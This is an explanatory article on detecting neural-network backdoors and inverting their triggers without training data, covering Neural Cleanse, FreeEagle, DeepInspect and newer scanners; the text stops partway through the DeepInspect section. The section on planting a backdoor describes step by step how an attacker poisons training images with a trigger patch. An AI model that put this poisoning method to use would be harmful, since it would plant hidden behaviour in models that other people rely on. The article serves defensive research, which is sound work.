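# Recovering backdoor triggers from a trained model without its training data, and the limits of generative reconstruction

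## Backdoors, triggers and what a defender without the training data can use

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or change chosen by the attacker. On all other inputs, the model works as its user expects. Much of the literature calls backdoors trojans. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the first demonstration by tampering with training data. One of their models classified American road signs correctly but returned "speed limit" when a yellow square appeared on a stop sign. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the model misclassified the photograph with 95% confidence.

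Trigger inversion works backwards from the trained model to find a pattern that could activate the backdoor. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists it as "trigger reconstruction" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, alongside cleaning the training data and inspecting the trained model for signs of tampering. It is useful because it gives the defender a pattern to examine, test and use to patch the model, by retraining it on inputs that carry the pattern and their correct labels.

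### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The function has a very large number of values, called weights, which training adjusts to lower a loss. The loss is a number that is large when the probabilities disagree with the labels on a set of examples. Training does not check whether those labels are true, and data poisoning exploits this.

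Suppose an attacker wants a classifier that sorts 32×32 colour images into ten classes to output "airplane" on demand. The attacker picks 500 of the 50,000 training images, none of them airplanes, paints a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner of each, relabels them all "airplane", and trains the model as usual. The model still learns the ordinary task from the 49,500 unaltered images. The 500 altered images show dogs, trucks and frogs, but they all contain the square, so the easiest way to lower the loss on them is to associate the square with "airplane". The white square is the planted trigger, and "airplane" is the target class.

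Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, ran almost this attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of such images. They poisoned 1% of the data with a 3×3 patch, but placed it at a random position in each image. Across 51 different patches, the backdoor worked on an average of 98.7% of stamped images without reducing accuracy on ordinary ones.

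Ordinary testing fails to detect a backdoor because it measures accuracy on clean inputs, which are correctly labelled and contain no trigger, and a backdoored model performs well on these. In Gu and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiments with a single bright pixel as the trigger, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an honestly trained network's, and for some versions of the attack it was lower. Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When they rebuilt the final layers of a backdoored American traffic sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its average accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

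The usual measure of a trigger's strength is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs from other classes that the trigger sends to the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) leaves the target class out of the count. Including it would inflate the ASR. If the target class is "airplane", an accurate model gives a picture of an airplane that label with or without a white square added as a trigger. With ten equally common classes, a pattern that had no effect would score about 10% if airplanes counted.

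### The mask, the pattern and the trigger dimension

Most methods for recovering image triggers rest on one way of writing down a stamped image, which Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used for an early and influential inversion method. Let $x$ be an image, with $x_{i,j,c}$ its value at row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue). The trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which holds colour values, and a mask $m$, which fixes where and how strongly the pattern replaces the image:

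$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel is unchanged. For the white square, $m$ is 1 on nine pixels and 0 on the other 1,015, and $\Delta$ has its maximum value in all three channels of those nine. Mask values between 0 and 1 blend the pattern with the original pixel. An attacker might want these values for a fainter trigger, such as the half-transparent black-framed glasses that Guo and colleagues describe in an attack on face recognition. Defenders want them because a mask that can change smoothly is much easier to search over than one restricted to 0 and 1.

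With this notation the attacker's training problem, in the form Guo and colleagues give it, is to choose weights $\theta$ for the model $f_\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(A(x,m,\Delta)),\,t\big)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $D_b$ the untouched images with their true labels $y$, $D_p$ the images chosen for poisoning, and $t$ the target class. The attacker fixes $m$, $\Delta$ and $t$ and solves for $\theta$. The defender holds $\theta$ and wants to get back to $m$, $\Delta$ and $t$, usually without either set of images.

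Not every trigger fits the formula. Some attacks warp the whole image slightly, which moves pixels instead of replacing them, and others tint it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes sepia-style filters used as triggers because many inversion methods search for a compact patch.

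The difficulty of the search depends a good deal on the trigger dimension, the number of free values in the pattern. A 3×3 colour patch has 3×3×3 = 27 values, a 16×16 patch has 768, and a pattern covering the whole 32×32 image has 3,072. Even the 3×3 patch has too many possible patterns to try them all, about 10<sup>65</sup> with 256 brightness levels per value. These counts also assume the mask is known. A defender who knows that the trigger is a 3×3 square but not where it is has 900 positions to consider, and one who knows neither its shape nor its position also has to find up to 1,024 mask values.

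### What the defender has to work with

A defender with the poisoned training set could use existing methods to look for the 500 odd images directly. But people who use a model often did not train it. They download it, buy it, or send the training out to a company with more computing power. Reese and colleagues say TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because users of third-party models often have little or no view of the training data. Chen, Fu and colleagues point out in *DeepInspect* that training data may contain personal information and so is not normally supplied with the model. Even when the data is available, Reese and colleagues doubt that anyone can check every sample a modern system trains on, particularly when some of it comes from the open internet.

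A defender without the training data may still have other data, and published methods differ in what data they assume more than their titles suggest. Many assume a small set of clean inputs. Wang and colleagues give their defender a set of correctly labelled samples, like those usually kept for checking accuracy. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes DeBackdoor, a method that works with clean samples amounting to less than 1% of the training set. These images don't contain the trigger, and the defender uses them only to test candidate patterns by applying the patterns to them.

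In the stricter data-free setting, the defender uses no real inputs from the model's task at any step. The defender still needs inputs to which the candidate pattern can be applied, so they make substitutes. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes one detector that uses a few samples and another that can run on random noise. Chen and colleagues instead extract artificial images from the model by searching for inputs that it assigns to a given class with high probability.

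In a mixed condition between these, the defender reconstructs the trigger without real inputs but scores it on some. This condition is easy to miss because measuring ASR requires real inputs, such as test images. In a research paper, the experimenter may use these inputs only to evaluate the method. If the method also uses them to choose among candidate triggers or to decide when to stop, a defender needs them too, and the method as a whole is not data-free.

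Defenders also differ in how much access they have to the model. A defender with the weights can compute anything about the model, including its gradients (explained below). Others can only submit an image and get back either ten class probabilities or just the predicted label. Suppose a candidate patch raises the probability of "airplane" on a picture of a dog from 2% to 6%. A defender who sees the probabilities can tell that the patch is a step in the right direction, but one who sees only labels gets "dog" both times. Papers tend to call both restricted settings "black-box" despite this large difference. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) sort earlier work by the access it requires. For example, the method B3D assumes class probabilities, while AEVA uses only the predicted label.

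The amount of data a defender has and their level of access to the model vary independently. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository may have all its weights but no suitable images. A hospital that rents a diagnostic service may have thousands of its own scans but see only the labels the service returns.

### Four goals that are easy to confuse

Papers on trigger inversion report success at several different things. For the airplane example they come apart like this:

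| Goal | What the defender can say afterwards |
|---|---|
| Detecting a backdoor | This model has a backdoor. |
| Naming the target class | The backdoor leads to "airplane". |
| Functional recovery | This pattern sends at least, say, 90% of other images to "airplane". |
| Exact recovery | The attacker used a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner. |

Hwang and Seok give functional recovery a precise form. Let $Z$ be the set of candidate triggers, $T_z(x)$ the input $x$ after applying candidate $z$, and $D_{\neg t}$ the distribution of inputs whose true class is not $t$. The ASR of a candidate is

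$$g_f(z) = \Pr_{x\sim D_{\neg t}}\big[f(T_z(x)) = t\big]$$

where $f$ now returns the predicted label. Recovery succeeds if the procedure returns any $z$ with $g_f(z)\ge\tau$, for a threshold $\tau$ set in advance. The planted trigger plays no part in the definition. A blotch of green and purple that reaches the threshold is as good an answer as the white square.

The goals in the table do not each include the ones above them. A defender can detect a backdoor from statistical oddities in the weights without recovering any pattern. And a pattern that works does not by itself prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because models without backdoors are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes that fool a model. Some of these work across many images. Reese and colleagues report that the resemblance between such perturbations and triggers, along with ordinary misclassification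 by poorly trained models, complicated detection throughout TrojAI.

A defender can check whether functional recovery has succeeded, but not exact recovery. Anyone with some real inputs and the ability to query the model can measure a candidate pattern's attack success rate, but only the attacker can confirm that the pattern is the planted one. A pattern that works may not be the planted one, since Qiao and colleagues, among others, have found backdoored models that respond to many patterns.

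### Gradients, generators and measures of spread

A gradient is a list of slopes. Stamp a candidate patch on some images and compute the loss, here a number that falls as the model's answers move towards "airplane". Now raise one of the patch's 27 values very slightly. The loss shifts a little, and the ratio of the two changes is the slope for that value. The gradient collects all 27 slopes. Moving every value a small step against its slope lowers the loss, and doing this over and over is gradient descent:

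$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta - \eta\,\nabla_{\!\Delta}\, L\big(f_\theta(A(x,m,\Delta)),\,t\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training a network is the same procedure applied to its weights. Trigger inversion holds the weights still and moves the patch. A defender who has the weights gets all the slopes from one backward calculation through the network, whether there are 27 or 768, while a defender with class probabilities has to estimate them from repeated queries. Predicted labels give no useful slope, since a label stays put under small changes and then jumps. For the same reason, methods that aim for a high ASR usually push up the probability of the target class instead.

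A generator is a network that can produce many candidate triggers, whereas gradient descent on a patch produces only one. The generator takes a short list of random numbers, called noise, and outputs a candidate trigger. Different noise can give a different trigger, so a trained generator represents a distribution of patterns. The defender trains the generator's weights by gradient descent and keeps the suspect model's weights fixed. A conditional generator also takes a class as input, so one network can propose triggers for "airplane", "dog" and every other class.

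The best-known way to train a generator is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which pairs it with a second network called the discriminator. The discriminator is trained to distinguish real examples, such as photographs of faces, from the generator's output, while the generator is trained to produce output that the discriminator classifies as real. The two improve in turns until, ideally, the generated examples are indistinguishable from real ones. This requires a set of real examples, and as Qiao and colleagues observe, nobody has a set of working triggers to train on. Chen and colleagues instead use the suspect model itself, with its weights fixed, in place of the discriminator. The generator in a GAN may also learn to produce little beyond a few outputs that work, a well-known failing that matters here.

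Entropy puts a number on that kind of narrowness. For a random quantity $X$ that takes each value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A generator that always produces the same patch has entropy 0. One that produces eight patches equally often has entropy ln 8, about 2.08 nats, and if it strongly favours one of the eight the figure is lower. For values that vary continuously an integral replaces the sum, and an even spread over a region of volume $V$ has entropy ln $V$. Pushing entropy up while insisting that the patches work therefore pushes the generator to cover all the working patches evenly. The trouble is that entropy is hard to estimate from samples when each sample is a list of 27 numbers, let alone 768.

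Mutual information measures how much knowing one random quantity tells about another. It is the drop in entropy that the knowledge brings:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z)$$

where $H(X\mid Z)$ is the entropy left in $X$ once $Z$ is known. Let $Z$ be the noise and $X$ the patch, and suppose for simplicity that the noise takes only four equally likely values. If each gives a different patch, the mutual information is ln 4, about 1.39 nats. If all four give the same patch it is 0. In both cases the noise settles completely which patch comes out, so $H(X\mid Z)$ is 0 and the mutual information equals the entropy of the patches. Qiao and colleagues build on this equality, because a neural network can be trained to estimate mutual information from samples.

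## Searching for one trigger by gradient descent, with real or substitute inputs

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for the smallest part of an image that a defender can overwrite to make the model assign every input to a given class. If an attacker has trained the model to classify any image with a white 3×3 square as "airplane", changing those nine pixels is enough. The model has no such trigger for "dog", so a pattern that turns trucks, frogs and ships into dogs has to outweigh everything in those pictures that looks like a truck, a frog or a ship, and it usually has to cover far more of the image. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target class, and the small pattern is a candidate trigger.

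### One search per class

The defender picks a class $t$, treats it as the possible target, and looks for the mask $m$ and pattern $\Delta$ that solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X} L\big(f_\theta(A(x,m,\Delta)),\,t\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images. The second term is a penalty that grows with the L1 norm of the mask, which here is just the sum of its values: 9 for the white square, 1,024 for a mask that covers a whole 32×32 image. Without the penalty, the search could paste an airplane over every picture and count that as a success. If the weight $\lambda$ were too large, it would leave the pictures alone. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ as the search runs so that the pattern keeps sending more than 99% of the images to $t$.

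Each gradient step updates $m$ and $\Delta$ together. When the search converges, the defender repeats it for the next class. A ten-class model therefore requires ten searches, which produce ten masks and their patterns.

The search time therefore grows with the number of classes. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. They noticed that the ranking of classes by mask size settles after about a dozen steps, so they stopped every search early and then finished it for only the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison. This took 1.3 hours and gave almost the same result.

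### The anomaly index

The mask norms still have to be turned into a verdict. A fixed size limit would not work, because the number of pixels it takes to flip a clean class varies from task to task. Wang and colleagues instead compare each class with the other classes of the same model. If $s_t$ is the mask norm for class $t$, its anomaly index is

$$a_t = \frac{\lvert s_t - \operatorname{med}(s)\rvert}{1.4826\,\cdot\,\operatorname{med}_k\,\lvert s_k - \operatorname{med}(s)\rvert}$$

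The denominator contains the median absolute deviation, the middle value of all the classes' distances from the median. One extreme class would inflate a standard deviation but hardly affects this measure. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution.

Suppose ten searches return masks with norms 20, 60, 75, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 and 150. The median is 95. The sorted distances from it are 5, 5, 15, 15, 20, 25, 35, 35, 55 and 75, and their median is 22.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 33.4. The smallest mask is 75 below the median, so its index is 75 / 33.4 = 2.25. Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index is above 2 and its mask norm is below the median, so this model counts as backdoored. They ignore unusually large masks, which only mean that a class is hard to reach.

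The verdict in this example is close. If the smallest norm were 30 instead of 20, the median and the spread would stay the same, but the index would fall to 1.95 and the model would pass.

False alarms are also more likely than the cutoff suggests. Wang and colleagues say that, if the norms are normally distributed, a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but that applies to a single class. If a clean model's ten norms were independent and normal, about one clean model in five would have at least one norm low enough to be flagged by chance.

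The index also relies on most classes being clean. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for many of the 43 classes of a traffic-sign model, the index became unreliable once more than eight classes were affected, because there were too many small masks for any to stand out. The individual searches still recovered patterns that looked like the planted ones.

The original tests covered six backdoored models and their six clean counterparts. Four of the backdoors used a white square covering about 1% of the image, and the other two came from an earlier attack on face recognition, with triggers covering 7%. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. The method also flagged clean classes in two of the backdoored face-recognition models, 23 in one and a single class in the other.

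Neural Cleanse did worse in later tests. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* compared it with a rival detector on 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks, and Neural Cleanse flagged 48 of the backdoored networks and 31 of the clean ones. Reese and colleagues report better results for trigger inversion, the family of methods that grew out of Neural Cleanse. It reached acceptable accuracy in more than half of the TrojAI rounds, each with its own set of test models. They add that trigger inversion assumes a small and consistent trigger, and Neural Cleanse does fail to distinguish the target class from the others as triggers grow.

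Each search also returns only one pattern. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign model, each a white square in a different position, all leading to the same class. One run found and patched only one of them. It took three rounds of searching and patching to bring the ASR of all nine below 5%.

### What the real images contribute

Neural Cleanse needs a set of real images, $X$, on which the defender stamps each candidate pattern. Wang and colleagues used the training set as $X$ in their main experiments and found that test images worked about as well, so the real images do not have to come from the training data.

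The search finds different masks without the original images. Suppose the defender replaces $X$ with a single image of random noise, which the model labels "frog". An empty mask, with norm 0, is then enough to get the label "frog", so "frog" looks like the target class whatever the attacker did. The other nine masks are not much more useful, because noise contains no object, such as a truck, for the pattern to outweigh. A faint smudge that wouldn't change the label of a truck photograph may be enough to change the label of the noise. A single real photograph has a similar problem, because the search can settle on an adversarial perturbation that works only on that photograph. The defender needs a varied set of images to force the search to find a pattern that works regardless of what else is in the picture.

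The set can be small if the test measures more than mask size. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* describes a detector that uses five images per class, or two per class for traffic signs. For each class, the defender computes one pattern that changes the label of all images from other classes but leaves the class's own images alone, and a separate pattern for each image that makes the model assign it to the class. In a backdoored model, both kinds of pattern tend to use the attacker's shortcut, so they produce similar activity in the layer before the final classification, whereas for a clean class the activity differs. On the same 170 networks, this detector correctly labelled 82 of the backdoored networks and 84 of the clean ones.

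### Minimising pixel changes without a mask

The search in Neural Cleanse has a weakness unrelated to the input data, which arises because the mask and pattern are multiplied together. In the stamped image $A = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$, a small change in the colour $\Delta$ has an effect proportional to the mask $m$, and a small change in the mask has an effect proportional to $\Delta - x$. Where the mask value is 0.05, the gradient for the colour is a twentieth of what it would be at a mask value of 1, so the colour of that pixel barely improves. While the colour is close to the image's own, the gradient does little to increase the mask.

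In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 model to find a pattern that makes it classify planes as dogs. Many of the mask values ended up between 0 and 0.1, too faint to look like a trigger. But deleting the faint pixels made the attack success rate (ASR) drop quickly, so the pattern depended on them.

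Their remedy is to drop the mask and give each pixel value two free numbers, $b_p$ for brightening and $b_n$ for darkening:

$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_p + 1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_n + 1\big)\Big)$$

Here clip limits the result to the valid range of 0 to 255. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so each term ranges from no change to the largest possible change and is nearly flat at both ends. A second part of the loss adds up the changes over all pixels, counting only the largest change among each pixel's three colour channels.

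The flat ends let a pixel stay at "no change" unless the gradient of the classification loss is large enough to move it. If a single tanh covered the whole range from full darkening to full brightening, "no change" would fall on the steepest part of the curve, and few pixels would stay there.

The new form adds to a pixel's value instead of replacing it, which also changes which triggers the search can represent. It can still represent a pure white square, since the largest brightening takes any pixel to 255, but not an opaque mid-grey square, because the amount to add would depend on the original pixel value.

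For planes and dogs, the Neural Cleanse pattern changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images, while the new one changed 39 pixels and worked on 83%. Across eight pairs of classes in ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, Tao and colleagues raised the average ASR from 42% to 62%. Their patterns changed between 432 and 822 pixels, compared with more than 25,000 for Neural Cleanse, and took less than half the time to find.

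All of these figures come from models with no planted backdoor. They show that the optimiser is better at finding small patterns that work.

There is less evidence from backdoored models. An existing scanner had nearly 90% accuracy on 300 models from TrojAI, and replacing its search with the new one added two percentage points. The gain was clearer against WaNet, an attack that warps the whole image. Neural Cleanse gave the four published WaNet models anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, all below the cutoff, while the new search gave them indices between 2.25 and 3.15.

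No pattern of added pixels can reproduce a warp, so the search achieved functional recovery at best. Tao and colleagues think the models learned low-level features such as curly lines during poisoning, and that the search found a compact pattern that causes the same response.

The search may also find a pattern that makes the model predict "airplane" by imitating wings and a fuselage, which is not evidence of a backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes adding a penalty to the objective for patterns that rely on the class's ordinary features. This steers the search towards directions where a trigger is more likely to lie. Defenders can add the penalty to many existing detectors.

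Tao and colleagues' method still needs images to stamp the trigger on. They used 100 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, and they say it is unclear how to extend the method to a defender who has no images.

### Substitute images from model inversion

A defender with no images can try to make some from the model. Model inversion applies gradient descent to a whole image instead of a patch. The defender starts from an arbitrary image $x$, chooses a class $c$, and repeats

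$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\nabla_{\!x}\,L\big(f_\theta(x),\,c\big)$$

until the model assigns $x$ to class $c$ with high confidence. Doing this for every class, from several starting points, gives a set of images that can take the place of $X$ in the Neural Cleanse search.

The resulting images seldom look like photographs. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024), which uses the technique so that an attacker doesn't have to collect data, reports that in most cases the inverted image does not closely resemble the original training data. This is because the procedure optimizes only for the model's confidence, which is also high for many images that no camera would produce.

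Unrealistic substitute images may be less of a problem for trigger inversion than they seem. The search needs inputs that the model classifies as trucks and frogs, so that the pattern has to overcome the evidence for those classes, but a person doesn't have to recognise them. A pattern found this way may still fail on real photographs. Several data-free defences, including DeepInspect, use such substitute images. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (2022) presents FRED, which uses them in place of clean data to remove backdoors, and suggests supplying them to other defences.

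If the model is backdoored, the synthetic airplanes may contain the planted trigger, because drawing the white square may be the easiest way to make the model confident about "airplane". This does no harm while the defender is searching for a pattern that leads to "airplane", because the defender stamps that pattern on images of the other nine classes. But later retraining the model on synthetic airplanes that contain the square, with the label "airplane", would teach it the backdoor again.

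### Starting from noise and maximising activations

If the model's strongest response is to the trigger, a defender can look for the strongest response directly and see what turns up. The data-free detector in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* works this way. It starts from an image $x$ of random noise and searches for a mask and a pattern that drive up activity inside the network:

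$$\max_{m,\Delta,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, r_i\big(A(x,m,\Delta)\big) \;-\; \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad \text{with } 0\le w_i\le 1,\ \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the activation (the output) of neuron $i$ in the layer just before the final classification layers. The search also chooses the weights $w_i$, which must add up to 1, so it does best by concentrating them on the neurons it can activate most strongly. In a backdoored network, these should be the neurons that respond to the trigger. Nobody has to pick them by hand, and the objective does not involve a class.

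The target class comes out of the test statistic. A logit is the raw score a model gives a class before it converts the scores to probabilities. For each class $k$, the defender averages the rise in its logit $f_k$ over $N$ noise images:

$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f_k\big(A(x_i,m_i,\Delta_i)\big) - f_k(x_i)\Big]$$

If some $L_k$ exceeds a threshold, the model counts as backdoored with target class $k$.

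The inspection uses no real inputs and returns a visible pattern as well as a verdict. In the published examples, patterns from backdoored networks show the shape of the planted cross, triangle or watermark, while those from clean networks look like noise. The colour and position are sometimes wrong. The paper suggests this is because convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, may have enlarged the set of patterns the network responds to. The comparison is by eye, and a resemblance does not show how many real photographs the pattern would cause the network to misclassify.

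The detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, using only noise as input. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC fell to 0.7 for backdoors that worked only 30% of the time. To judge a single model, the defender also needs a score threshold, which the AUC does not provide.

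Independent tests gave much lower figures. In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the detector on patch triggers, setting its threshold to flag about 5% of clean models. It caught 76% of backdoored 50-layer networks, 23% of 22-layer ones, and none of the 16-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect that deeper networks allow a cleaner reconstruction of the input image.

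### FreeEagle: optimising inside the network

FreeEagle, a method by Fu and colleagues, cuts the network in two at a middle layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers that describe its features, and the later layers, written $g$ here, turn that list into class probabilities. Any trigger, whether a patch, a tint or a warp, is encoded in this list as features. The defender can therefore search for suitable lists directly, without reconstructing the images that would produce them.

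For each class $c$, the defender starts from a random list $h$ and minimises

$$L\big(g(h),\,c\big) + \lambda\,\lVert h\rVert_2$$

where the second term keeps the numbers small. They do this twice and average the results, which gives one artificial representation $h_c$ for each class. This is model inversion halfway into the network. It has fewer layers to work back through, and Fu and colleagues argue that the smaller search space makes the results more stable.

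The test looks at the probability left over for the wrong classes. The defender feeds each $h_c$ through $g$ and records the probabilities of all the other classes. In a backdoored model, the later layers have learned to give the trigger's feature priority over ordinary ones, and a trace of this remains even when the trigger is absent: the target class gets a little more probability than it should. The amounts may be tiny, but they all point to the same class. If $v_k$ is the average probability that the other classes' representations give to class $k$, the statistic is

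$$M = \frac{\max_k v_k - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the $v_k$, the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking.

Both high and very low values of $M$ are suspicious. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the class "cat" already has a raised $v_k$, because dogs look like cats. A mild backdoor adds another raised class, which increases $Q_3$ and makes the top class stand out less. In Fu and colleagues' examples, the clean model had $M = 0.96$, one backdoored model had 3.68 and another 0.40. So they score each model by how far $M$ is from a typical clean value, which they set at 1.0 for colour images. The three models score 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60.

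On patch triggers that work on every class, FreeEagle detected 97% to 99% of backdoored models across four datasets and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of clean ones. It also does better than Neural Cleanse on triggers that work only on inputs from certain classes. A search for a pattern that flips every input will miss such a trigger, and checking every pair of classes with Neural Cleanse multiplies the computation by the number of classes. FreeEagle's table of left-over probabilities already covers every pair. On class-specific patch triggers, FreeEagle detected between 71% and 89% of backdoored models, while Neural Cleanse detected at most 23%. FreeEagle took 81 seconds on a CIFAR-10 model, while Neural Cleanse took more than an hour on the same model.

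Detection rates are lower when the defender does not know which attack to expect. With a single threshold for all datasets, networks and attacks, FreeEagle detected 65% of backdoored models, Neural Cleanse 28% and the noise-based detector 11%, at false-alarm rates of 4% to 5%.

FreeEagle detects whether a model has a backdoor and identifies the target class, but it does not recover the trigger. The lists $h_c$ represent the classes rather than the backdoor, and they are not images.

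The method also still depends on data through its threshold. Inspecting a model takes no real inputs, but Fu and colleagues set the threshold using 30% of the clean and backdoored models they had trained for each setting, and they needed the datasets to train those models. A defender inspecting a rare-disease classifier, one of their example uses for data-free detection, could not easily do the same.

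### Faster verdicts without a trigger

By 2026, detectors that do not search for a trigger were faster than these methods and had higher reported accuracy. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which reads only the weights of the final layer. Backdoor training tends to leave marks there, such as a raised average weight for the target class or an unusually large constant added to its score. No single mark appears in every attack, so the scanner combines several and compares the result with the average for clean models. It takes about a millisecond per model and needs no images, noise or gradients.

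They also re-tested the older methods on models with ten kinds of trigger, most of them not simple patches, and tuned every method's threshold for each dataset and network. These are the results for 180 backdoored and 66 clean CIFAR-10 models:

| Method | What it works on | What it returns | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Real images | Class and pattern | 53% | 18% |
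| Data-free TrojanNet detector | Random noise | Class and pattern | 20% | 5% |
| FreeEagle | Artificial representations inside the network | Class | 27% | 18% |
| DFBScanner | Final-layer weights | Class | 88% | 2% |

The developers of the winning method ran this comparison on their own benchmark. Still, the two data-free searches did so badly that their original results seem specific to the networks and triggers used in their first experiments.

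*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, by an overlapping group (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), introduces HTell, a detector that works deeper in the network than FreeEagle and uses no optimisation. HTell feeds random numbers straight into the last part of the network, called the head, and averages the output probabilities. Backdoor training tends to enlarge the region of inputs that the head assigns to the target class, so random inputs land there more often than expected. In tests on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.0% of the backdoored models and falsely flagged 2.1% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model.

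*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to reconstruct internal representations, much as FreeEagle does, and measures how strongly they dominate the output. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Yu, Yin and colleagues, it detected 86% of backdoored models but also flagged 62% of clean ones.

Both new detectors depend on reference models, as FreeEagle does. Yu, Yin and colleagues calibrated HTell on 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner's settings came from 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. Such settings may not work well on models from elsewhere. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) reports that, in a study of more than 30,000 models, existing data-free methods failed on most pre-trained ones. This is a serious problem because the models people download are usually pre-trained.

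Even a correct verdict doesn't give the defender a pattern to use for patching. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign model, the planted trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.4%. They retrained the model for one pass over a tenth of the training data, with the recovered pattern stamped on a fifth of those images, and the ASR fell to 0.14%. The same retraining on clean images alone left it at 95.7%. Some recent data-free methods do return candidate triggers. *DISTIL* (2025), for example, generates them with a diffusion model.

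## Training a generator against the suspect model

Neural Cleanse and the methods that followed it search for one pattern at a time. A defender can instead train a generator to output candidate triggers, and use the suspect model to check whether they work. *DeepInspect* (Chen et al., 2019) did this with artificial images extracted from the model, and *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning et al., 2020) used a validation set of real images.

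### A discriminator that never learns

DeepInspect and GangSweep both describe their method as a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a standard GAN, a generator and a discriminator are trained against each other. In these two methods, the suspect model serves as the discriminator and its weights never change, so only the generator learns. In their survey, Guo and colleagues call the suspect model a fixed, non-trainable discriminator.

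In each training step, the generator outputs a pattern, and the defender adds it to an image and runs the result through the suspect model. The loss is low if the model assigns the image to the class under investigation. The defender backpropagates the loss through the suspect model and the pattern to the generator, then updates only the generator's weights. Neural Cleanse also uses gradient descent on a fixed objective, but it adjusts the pattern directly rather than the weights of a network that produces patterns.

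A defender has no real triggers to train a discriminator on, so the generator is trained against the suspect model, which is a poorer guide. A discriminator trained on photographs of faces gives a bad score to anything that does not look like a face. The suspect model outputs only class probabilities, which show whether a pattern produces the target class but not whether it resembles a trigger an attacker would use. A white square and a green and purple blotch get the same loss if they are the same size and equally good at producing "airplane".

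### DeepInspect: one generator for all classes

DeepInspect starts without any real inputs, so Chen and colleagues use model inversion to extract substitute images covering every class, and train the generator on those. The generator $G(z,t)$ takes random noise $z$ and a class $t$, and outputs a pattern the same shape as the image. The defender adds this pattern to the image instead of overwriting part of it through a mask. Because $t$ varies randomly during training, a single network learns to produce candidate triggers for all classes.

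The loss has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[-\ln p_t(x')\big] \;+\; \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(D_{\text{prob}}(x')-1)^2\big] \;+\; \gamma_2\,\max\big(0,\ \lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1 - c\big), \qquad x' = x+G(z,t)$$

Here $p_t(x')$ is the probability the suspect model assigns to class $t$ for the altered image, $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the substitute images, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are weights.

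The first term is large when the pattern fails. It is 3.9 if the model gives "airplane" a probability of 2%, and 0.05 if the probability is 95%.

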